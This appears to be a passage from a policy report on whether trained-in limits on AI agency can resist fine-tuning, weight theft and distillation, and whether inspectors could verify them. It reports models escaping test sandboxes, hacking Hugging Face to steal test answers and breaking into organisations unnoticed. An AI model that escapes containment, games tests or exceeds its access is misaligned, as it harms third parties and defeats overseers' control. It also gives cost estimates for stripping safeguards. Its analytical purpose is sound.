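Keeping part of the training process secret may not help much either. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train only 70% of a model's weights during pretraining and do not reveal which. Their proof covers a single small training step and the model's error on its original text, not on the attacker's task. In their tests, fine-tuning a model of about a billion parameters without knowing which weights had been trained still raised its accuracy at judging whether a review was positive from 51% to 76%, compared with 83% for an ordinary model.

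Other theoretical results support the same conclusion, though they need stronger assumptions or cover narrower cases. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proves that unlearning can delay relearning only up to a limit, but it assumes that the loss is shaped like a single bowl, which is not true of large networks. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) finds that, under certain conditions, the damage that harmless fine-tuning does to safety training grows with the fourth power of training time. Doubling the time would then do 16 times as much damage, so a short test could greatly understate the risk. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the attacker decides how long to train after the defender has finished. In all 72 of their runs on defended models, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start.

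### Does the limit apply to an absent ability?

It is an open question whether the theorem applies to an ability the model never learned, because leaving data out of pretraining is not a way of raising curvature. In the formula for the number of steps, a missing ability might appear as a greater distance to the weights the attacker wants, and the theorem gives the attacker no way to shorten that distance.

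Absence does not guarantee slow learning either. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove this with a model that has a single weight *a*. The input *x* is either 1 or −1, the model outputs *a* × *x*, and the correct answer is *x* itself. With *a* = 0, the output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. The loss is

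*loss = ½ × (a − 1)²*

and its slope at *a* = 0 is −1. One training step with a learning rate of 1 therefore sets *a* to 1, and the model is right every time. It could learn so fast because the input already contained everything the task required.

Real models are far more complicated, but an AI research assistant trained without examples of agents at work may be similar, in that fine-tuning would only have to connect skills it already has.

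Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also retested the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues on biosecurity questions. They rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs or giving it any new data, and then trained it for 293 steps. Its accuracy on the questions it trained on reached 69.3%, compared with 58.5% without the rewriting and 68.9% for an unfiltered model. A different rewriting made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is an artifact of the particular weights that represent the model.

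That goes further than their evidence. They sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one they compared it with, and an attacker could presumably speed up both. On questions not used in training, the filtered model still scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, although with three runs each this difference could be chance. They also trained on exam questions, not scientific text. Still, the retest shows that a step count depends on the form of the weights as well as on what the model has learned.

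The same problem affects ρ, the ratio of the effort needed to restore an ability to the effort needed to create it. In another experiment, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues removed an ability from a very small language model. Relearning it took 252 steps on average, while a model that had never learned the task needed 75, so ρ measured in steps was about 3.4. In one run, rewriting the weights cut relearning from 280 steps to 25, a third of what the untrained model had needed. A fair comparison would also rewrite the untrained model's weights in the same way. To measure ρ properly, a tester has to find the attack that takes the least effort on each model.

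### The ceiling on restoration cost

An attacker can always ignore the protected model and build the ability in another one, however well the defence works. In 2022, *Self-Destructing Models* set the goal of making it no easier for a harmful user to adapt the protected model than to start from scratch. Rosati and colleagues exclude from their threat model attackers who can afford to train from scratch or to distil the model (train a new one on its outputs). Sakamoto and colleagues also exclude these attackers and state that no defence can withstand them. They put the costs of training from scratch and distillation at the same order of magnitude.

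This gives an upper bound:

*restoration cost ≤ cost of a comparable unprotected model + creation cost*

Dividing by the creation cost gives a bound on ρ:

*ρ ≤ 1 + (cost of a comparable unprotected model / creation cost)*

If anyone can download a comparable model, getting one costs almost nothing and ρ cannot be much higher than 1. The standard that Shah and colleagues set for removing an ability is then also about the best any defence can achieve.

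If no comparable model is available, the ceiling on a thief's spending can be much higher. Pretraining Qwen3-32B took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip and $3 per chip-hour, that is nearly 5 million chip-hours, or about $15 million, excluding data and staff. But Qwen3-32B is free to download, so a thief who steals a protected model of similar quality never has to spend more than it costs to turn Qwen3-32B into an agent. For moderately difficult software repairs, that is between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

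The ceiling also falls over time, without anyone attacking the protected model. Free models improve, people publish more records of agents at work, and training methods get cheaper. If the cost of matching a $15 million model fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), it would be about $185,000 after four years. It would drop to almost nothing as soon as someone released a comparable model. Even a perfect lock would therefore protect a model only while that model is better than what people can get elsewhere. The research assistant's job is modest enough that free models could probably do it before the company finished training the assistant.

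## How could weights be stolen, and what would a thief still need?

Most people who have another company's weights downloaded them legally after the developer published them. Weights meant to stay private can also get out if a customer or partner leaks a copy, an employee takes one, or criminals or a state's hackers break in. A leak to the internet makes the weights available to everyone. A state would more likely keep a stolen model to itself because, as Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, getting caught would harm its diplomatic relations. The developer might then never learn that someone was retraining its model.

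### Five levels of security

The terms usually used to discuss weight theft come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5.

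| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | 4 |
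| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

RAND's security levels don't include insiders as a threat until SL3, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for one or both of the state classes.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL4 and SL5 are defined by the attackers a system should stop, but whether RAND's measures would stop them is a matter of informed opinion. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

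Some of the stronger measures exploit the size of large models. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each in one byte, so that a full copy takes 10¹² bytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 × 10⁹ bytes per second. If the hardware allowed only a million bytes per second to leave, the copy would take much longer:

*10¹² / (1.25 × 10⁹) = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes*

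*10¹² / 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days*

RAND includes such limits at SL4, though its experts argued over whether they would work and how much they would burden legitimate users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes another scheme, which aims to stretch a covert theft from minutes and hours to days and years. These measures protect small models much less. If the research assistant has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, a thief could copy it out through the same bottleneck in four and a half hours.

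### How secure are developers now?

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says that the security levels developers have reached are not public, and that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that security varies between developers.

Anthropic has published a security target. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, under which the company should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. The attackers in scope include criminal groups, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. They don't include a state that designs a new attack specifically against Anthropic, and the company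 expects to need a higher standard for that. In RAND's terms, the target is closest to SL3. Outsiders can't tell from the target how well Anthropic would withstand an attack.

The documents on SL5 are mostly plans. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, calls for a national effort to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which suggests that developers are not there yet. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in May 2026. Its references include US government specifications for rooms that hold secret intelligence and for enclosures that block radio signals, which gives some idea of what a company would have to build.

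RAND's classes of attacker may also be out of date. Nevo expects AI models to make less well-funded attackers more dangerous. If that is right, a system that reached SL3 in 2024 could now face SL4-quality attacks from non-state attackers.

### Leaks, thefts and escapes

Few leaks of model weights are publicly known. RAND counts one clear case and one arguable one in which a leading model leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after Meta had shared it with selected researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the leaked copy had already left the developer's own computers, so better security there would not have helped.

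Deliberate theft is harder to document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them, and several of its national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

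Weight theft is different from the theft of AI trade secrets, which are knowledge about how to build AI systems, though people sometimes confuse the two. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Such secrets are hard to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the RAND report on weights, identifies 44 ways to steal them and notes that a few lines of code or a short conversation can be enough.

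Someone who steals a training method still has to pay for the training, which by the earlier estimate came to about $15 million for a model like Qwen3-32B, but the resulting model never has the limit on agency. Stealing the weights avoids that cost, but the thief also gets any limit on agency the weights contain. Banerjee adds that a thief can learn a model's architecture from its weights, but little else about how to build the next one.

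The incidents of July 2026, in which AI agents left their test environments, belong in neither group. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the models broke out of a sealed-off environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. Anthropic then checked its past tests and found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations, in at least one case as early as April.

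"Escape" is a slightly misleading word. The agents reached other people's computers over the internet, but nothing in that account suggests that their weights were copied out or that anyone outside gained a model to retrain. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside machine, that would be weight theft by the model itself, a possibility that Banerjee lists. The incidents do suggest that companies might miss a thief's outgoing traffic, since OpenAI's models were loose for several days before the company noticed, and Anthropic learned of its own cases only when it went looking.

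### What the weights don't include

RAND argues that to misuse a stolen model, a thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and computation to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from them. But RAND's argument is about a thief who uses the model as it is. A thief who wants to turn a restricted model into an agent also needs computation and examples for fine-tuning, a scaffold, and people who can put it all together.

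Running the model takes less than one might expect. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-weight model needs at least 13 chips, or 16 with some room for work in progress. At $3 per chip-hour:

*16 × $3 = $48 per hour, or about $35,000 per month*

The research assistant, with 8 billion weights, would run on a good gaming computer. RAND estimated in 2024 that a frontier model costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens to run, so an agent that used a million tokens on a long task would cost less than $5.

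Restoring tool calls to a model of 32 billion parameters took less than $100 of computation. If a trillion-weight model needed the same 210 million tokens of training, the bill would grow in proportion to its size:

*6 × 10¹² × (2.1 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10²¹ operations*

That is about 875 chip-hours, or $2,600, and less if the model uses only some of its weights for each token, as many large models do. Fine-tuning needs more memory than running the model, but training only a small add-on keeps the difference small. None of this has been tried on a stolen frontier model. The work on tool calls also restored single calls much better than long tasks, so a thief who wanted reliable agents could spend far more.

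Good training examples may be harder to get than chips. Records of agents repairing software are free, but a thief who wants an agent for another job, such as finding and emailing the investigators of vaccine trials, has to record examples or have another capable model write them. Free scaffolds are available. A lack of skilled staff used to hold amateurs back, but it is probably a smaller obstacle now, given that Lukosiute, who has no background in biology, used a coding agent to retrain a genome model in a weekend.

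The following table is a judgement based on these figures, since nobody has surveyed thieves.

| What a thief needs | State | Company | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to well-guarded weights | Feasible for the most capable | Possible through an insider, at great legal risk | Very hard, unless someone leaks them |
| Chips for a few copies | Easy | Easy | Affordable if rented |
| Chips for many thousands of copies | Scarce for most | Scarce for all but the largest | Out of reach |
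| Computation for fine-tuning | Easy | Easy | Usually affordable |
| Examples of agents at work | Can make its own | Often has its own | Free for software, scarce for other work |
| Scaffold | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Skilled staff | Available to the most capable | Available | Scarce, but less so than before |

For a state, then, the hard part is running a stolen model at scale. Suppose that 16 chips can serve 50 agents at once (an invented figure). A hundred thousand agents would need 32,000 chips, which stealing the weights doesn't provide. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia also lacks the chips to undercut the original developer, so it couldn't profit by selling access to a stolen model. It would get more from a model that the developer had not yet released, particularly one that speeds up AI research.

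Better security makes a trained-in limit less useful as a second line of defence, because the thieves capable of getting past that security are also more likely to be able to remove the limit. A company at SL3 would mostly lose its weights to states, which have money and engineers. RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for a single way of taking control of a computer through the Chrome browser. An organisation that can pay for several of those won't be deterred by a few thousand dollars in fine-tuning costs.

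A limit that is cheap to remove can only stop thieves with very little money or skill, who would mostly get the weights through a leak. It may not stop even them for long. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that one person could strip the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale.

### Which copy did the thief take?

All of this assumes that the thief gets the model with the limit trained in. That assumption isn't safe, though no documented theft has tested the reasoning that follows.

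A developer usually has more than one version of a model. It may keep the base model from before post-training, copies saved during training, and a version without safeguards for testing the worst the model could do. Shah and colleagues recommend such tests, and OpenAI evidently runs some, because it had removed the guardrails from the models that attacked Hugging Face. Anyone who stole those weights would not have needed to remove the guardrails themselves. A thief would also have nothing to remove from a GRAM model if the stolen copy still had its removable modules.

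Extra copies also tend to be easier to steal. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among its 38 methods, and warns that such copies can defeat security that is otherwise comprehensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company has three versions of the research assistant. The restricted one that serves customers has a 1% chance of theft each year. An unrestricted one on the research network has a 5% chance, and an old unrestricted one on somebody's laptop has a 10% chance. If the three risks are independent:

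*chance of losing at least one copy = 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 15.4%*

*chance of losing at least one unrestricted copy = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%*

So in about 94% of the years with a theft, the thief would have an unrestricted copy. Tamper-resistant training on the customer version, however good, would matter only in the other 6%.

A company can address this by deleting old versions, or by guarding every unrestricted copy at least as well as the one it sells. But researchers need to work with unrestricted models, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to weights. Some wanted the number cut to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

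The risk of weight theft makes skipping agentic training look better. Fine-tuning a stolen model into an agent may be inexpensive, but a company that never trained an agent has no finished one to steal. A company that trains an agent and then makes a restricted version of it always has one. A company that sells both agentic and non-agentic models has one too, though separate defences could protect it if the thief breaks through only those around the non-agentic model.

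### Copying a model without its weights

A rival can use distillation without breaking in, by sending questions to a model through its ordinary interface and training another model on the answers. RAND counts this among the ways to steal a model, although it produces a new set of weights rather than a copy of the old ones. Distillation is also a common and often legitimate technique, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, notes that it is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

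On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that their advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that these companies have drawn billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They say Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

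Agency was among the abilities the companies allegedly wanted. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used outputs of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to train agentic functions, among other things, and Moonshot drew on 18 American models for agentic reasoning, coding and other skills. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found a published example from February 2026. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to coordinate agents.

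Chinese officials had answered similar charges before the advisory appeared. When the White House made its accusation in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. At talks in Chengdu in July, according to a US official quoted by Reuters, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

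Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed. The same US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), even Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who made the April accusation, says the resulting models don't replicate the full abilities of the American ones.

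The amounts of data suggest that both sides could be partly right. Ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 0.03% of the 36 trillion tokens used to pretrain Qwen3, so they can't have supplied most of what a Chinese model knows. But *mini-coder* became a passable software agent after training on only 5.5 billion tokens of agent records, so billions of well-chosen tokens could account for a good part of a model's agentic skill.

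A trained-in limit may hold up better against distillation than against theft. The fresh networks that Lee and colleagues trained on a restricted model's outputs did not inherit its hidden ability in Korean. Likewise, a rival who trained a new model only on the research assistant's answers would not get an agentic ability that the assistant never displayed, though its step-by-step advice might teach the new model something about planning. But this protects only the company's own model, since a rival who wants examples of agents at work can get them from another model that does act as an agent, as the six companies allegedly did.

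## Can an inspector or a treaty partner rely on a trained-in limit?

Suppose a treaty forbids AI systems that take more than ten steps of a task without a person's approval. The company behind the research assistant shows an inspector a version it trained to stop after ten steps. The inspector has to worry about thieves, but also about the company and its government, which hold the weights legally and could fine-tune them the day after the inspection.

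### What a test of the delivered model leaves out

The inspector could give the assistant 300 long tasks and check whether it stops each time. If it always does, a standard rule of statistics gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on how often it would fail:

*3 / 300 = 1%*

The test result applies only to the same weights, in the same scaffolds, on tasks like those in the test. Even then it may be too optimistic, because frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The inspector can also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and use it later to check that the company is still running the same file. But neither the test nor the fingerprint shows what the model could do after 50 updates.

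Governments test models as delivered. Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. A week after the launch, the British and American government AI testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model had to attack a simulated corporate network in 32 stages. It reached stage 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts.

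This test measured agency, at least in hacking, but UK AISI and CAISI describe no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would have had few refusals to remove, since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A model trained to stop after ten actions would have barely begun the attacks, so it would have looked far less capable on the same test, whatever it could do after a little retraining.

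### Fine-tuning the model before judging it

A tester can instead act as the attacker and train the model for the forbidden ability before measuring it. OpenAI did this before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but not build one like it from scratch. First they used reinforcement learning to reduce the model's refusals to nearly zero. Then they trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with a terminal.

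On one set of free-response questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused to answer, while a fine-tuned version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model would not have revealed what it could do after fine-tuning. On the four biology tests that OpenAI ran itself, the fine-tuned version scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, and this comparison contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

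Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. After training on 264 hacking puzzles, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the improvement was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on good approaches too early, which have little to do with hacking itself. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more training didn't fix these problems, because the model had already had extensive agentic training.

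The cybersecurity experiment measured how much more a trained agent could learn, not how fast a restricted one would recover, because nobody had limited gpt-oss's ability to act as an agent. Its result therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning can't restore agency. The free-response questions are probably a better guide to the research assistant, because in both cases training had hidden an ability that the model had. OpenAI also tracks a third kind of risk, self-improvement, which depends heavily on agency. Wallace and colleagues did not test it, because they judged that the model was far from the "High" level and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

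The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker might get more capability out of the model. Their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not add back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison understates what those models could do.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method. According to its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. OpenAI also said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but METR's main remaining complaint is that OpenAI did not share them or explain how it chose them. A treaty partner could not accept this, because without a published threshold the developer can decide after the test what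 counts as passing.

In July 2026, the American developer Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar but apparently narrower test on its open-weight model Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports a fine-tuning study meant to reveal the model's worst-case abilities, along with internal tests and tests by four outside organisations. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions refusal-suppressed variants for weapons-related knowledge and cybersecurity, which correspond to the first of OpenAI's two steps. It also lists tests of agentic capability, deception and sabotage, but mentions no retrained variants for these.

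Tse and colleagues, of Concordia AI (a Chinese safety organisation) and Z.AI (the developer of the GLM models), want worst-case fine-tuning to be a necessary step before any frontier open-weight release. They also want developers to test again after any material change to a model's training, tools or agentic abilities. Their framework is the best-developed proposal for this kind of testing, but it deliberately leaves out the risk of losing control of AI, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. It therefore does not cover agency as such.

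*The Safety Gap Toolkit* defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. An inspector could report the test result as the same kind of gap, measured on long tasks. If the assistant completes 2% of them as delivered and 60% after fine-tuning (invented numbers), the gap is 58 percentage points. The gap measures how much ability the cap was suppressing, but not how long it would take someone to restore it.

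### Restoration time

Arms control uses a similar quantity, called breakout. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* defines it as the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear bomb, which analysts often take to be 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The restrictions in the nuclear agreement with Iran lengthened this time to at least 12 months, according to the association's *Appendix D*. The agreement did not aim to make producing the material impossible. Ploughshares' *Breakout* explains that the length matters because other countries need enough time to notice the attempt and organise a strong response.

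For a model with a trained-in limit, the equivalent is restoration time, the shortest time in which someone who holds the weights could bring the forbidden ability back to a stated level. An inspector can rely on the limit only if

*restoration time > time to detect + time to respond*

*AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, applies the same idea to a pause in AI development. It proposes setting the permitted level of AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous abilities. That estimate is for building more powerful models, and removing a cap from an existing model should take far less time.

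The analogy has weaknesses. Enriched uranium must be shipped before another country can use it, but once somebody publishes a restored model, everyone else's restoration time falls to the time a download takes. Fine-tuning is also harder to detect than enrichment. US intelligence agencies judged that Iran, if it decided to build a bomb, would more likely use secret facilities than declared ones, but even secret facilities need centrifuges, which have few suppliers. Fine-tuning a model in secret requires chips that many businesses use every day.

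### A worked example

Take a model the size of Inkling, which has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for each token, and imagine that its developer had trained it to stop after ten steps. (The real Inkling has no such limit, and its developer recommends it for building agents.) Running it at full precision takes 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Assume that the attacker has 32, trains a small add-on, and uses 5.5 billion tokens of agent records, as the developers of *mini-coder* did. One attempt then takes

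*6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.35 × 10²¹ operations*

Assume also that the attacker needs ten attempts to find settings that work, and that each chip manages 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. This is half the speed assumed for earlier estimates, because models that use only some of their weights at a time are harder to train efficiently. The ten attempts take

*10 × 1.35 × 10²¹ / (32 × 2 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 24 days*

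At $4 per chip-hour, renting the chips would cost about $75,000, well below the budget of OpenAI's imagined attacker. With 1,024 chips, the same work would take less than a day.

The attacker also needs five days to set up the scaffold and tests, and has to find examples. Free examples exist for software repair, but for other work the attacker might record a capable open-weight agent doing the tasks. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo, whose weights it released in December, completes 65.4% of a set of software tasks, at an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task. If Ergo's success rate, time and cost were the same on the attacker's tasks, recording 20,000 successes would take about 30,600 attempts. A hundred copies running in parallel would finish these in three days, for about $43,000.

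If no available agent can do the work, people have to record the examples. If they need 4,000 records and each takes four hours, 20 people working 40 hours a week would finish in 20 weeks. In each case, the collection is smaller than 5.5 billion tokens, so the attacker repeats it until the model has trained on that many.

| Source of the examples | Restoration time with 32 chips | With 1,024 chips |
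|---|---|---|
| Free downloads | 29 days | 6 days |
| Recordings of an open-weight agent | 32 days | 9 days |
| Recordings of people | 169 days | 146 days |

If inspectors visit every 90 days and governments need another 60 days to respond, the restoration time has to exceed 150 days. Only one of the six cases meets that threshold, and it no longer does if the attacker rents more chips. Data changes the restoration time by up to 20 weeks, compared with about three weeks for computation. The limit would therefore last longest for work that no available agent can do, and if an agent that can do it were released, the restoration time would fall from months to weeks.

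All these times are based on the assumption that 5.5 billion tokens would be enough, which nobody has tested on a capped model of this size. An inspector would have to measure the restoration time, but the result would only be an upper bound, because a broader search, like the one in *TamperBench*, might find a faster attack. An inspector can therefore be much more confident in rejecting a trained-in limit than in accepting one.

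### What could back up the limit

Since fine-tuning a model takes so little time, an agreement would need ways to notice it or to make the altered model unusable.

Secure storage can show who copied the weights, and RAND's higher security levels aim to stop most thieves from copying them. But the owner can fine-tune the model inside the secure facility without copying the weights out, so inspectors would have to be inside the facility to detect it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving inspectors access to a company's code and its records of computer use, and argues that they could then verify even limits on post-training. They could detect a small run at a company they inspect, but not one on 32 rented chips somewhere else.

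A company that offers its model only as a service has a record of even a small fine-tuning run by a customer, though the data may look harmless. Thinking Machines Lab argues that hosted fine-tuning still gives users most of the benefits of open weights. But the company can fine-tune the model outside the service, and a treaty partner would have to trust the company's logs. The arrangement also ends if the company publishes the weights, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 after releasing it first to vetted security partners and then more widely through an interface.

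Hardware that runs only approved models could, in principle, be the best way to deal with small fine-tuning runs. The chip would check a model's fingerprint before loading it, so a thief could fine-tune the model but not run the result on such a chip. The check would have to cover add-ons as well as the main weights, and it would not stop someone from running an approved model in an unapproved scaffold. Nearly every chip that can run the model would also need the check. *AI breakout time* points out that a large stock of poorly monitored AI chips already exists.

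Monitoring large computations is the most practical of these measures for pretraining, but the least useful for detecting fine-tuning that removes a trained-in limit. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computation, its division between training and use, and the location of chips among the things that inspectors can check now or in the near future. It also notes that few companies have the necessary computing power. That is true of pretraining a frontier model, but all ten attempts in the worked example together use about 1/500 as much computation as pretraining Qwen3-32B did. Restoring Goedel-Prover-V2's tool calls took at most about a day on a single chip. If a treaty made countries declare every run of that size, inspectors would receive more reports from ordinary businesses than they could check.

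War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that each extra measure of assurance from closer monitoring may expose strategically valuable information, so solving one verification problem can worsen another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that its proposed treaty would carry this risk. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from 2025, expects both technical and political barriers for some kinds of AI activity, and severe political barriers for detailed rules on mobile devices in areas such as weapons. The gaming computer that could run the research assistant would be about as hard to inspect as those devices.

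### Rules for people who modify models

Current law mostly regulates modifications by their size, if it regulates them at all. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Those duties then cover only the modification. For Qwen3-32B, a third would be about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Restoring tool calls to a model of that size took at most 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 60,000 times less.

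The rule exempts the many businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes. But it would also exempt someone who turns a restricted model into an agent, because its threshold is based on the amount of computation used, not the ability added, and that change would fall far below the threshold.

The original developer has more to do. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to downstream users, because open-weight models are difficult to monitor after release. When the paper was written, in July 2025, the United States had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models, and Britain had no targeted framework. China's rules for generative AI covered both open and closed models, but dealt mainly with content, intellectual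 property and users' rights.

A developer can also use the model's licence to forbid people to remove a limit. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms achieve much, and cite Meta's models, which the Chinese military allegedly used although the licence prohibited it.

### Is a weak limit better than none?

Weak limits may still help because most people never try to remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to do so, though it warns about highly motivated attackers. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take substantial computation and expertise to run and retrain, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. Even the compressed version of Inkling needs eight H200 chips, or four of a newer type. Limits could also prevent accidents by making customers less likely to end up with an agent they never meant to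 build.

Critics reply that unskilled users can download models whose limits skilled users have already removed, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. People already share models stripped of refusals this way. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, reports in *Can open-weight models ever be safe* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds derived from gpt-oss. OpenAI had at least planned for this, since it judged gpt-oss by what the model could do without refusals.

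False assurance is most dangerous when a regulator or treaty partner counts a weak limit as compliance. Under the ten-step treaty, a country could legally run capped models on many thousands of chips and prepare the fine-tuning examples in advance. In the worked example, it could then turn all of the models into agents within a month, since it has to train the add-on only once. Its rivals would know this and might do the same. If these models were counted as potential agents from the start, each side would at least have a realistic idea of what the other could do.

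Both arguments apply a little differently to agency than to dangerous knowledge, because few people want help with a biological weapon but many want an assistant that does the work instead of explaining it. If a capped model were better than the free alternatives, someone would soon remove the cap for ordinary reasons, and many people would download the result. If it were no better, most people who want such an assistant would use an open-weight agent such as Ergo, and the cap would last because nobody had a reason to remove it.
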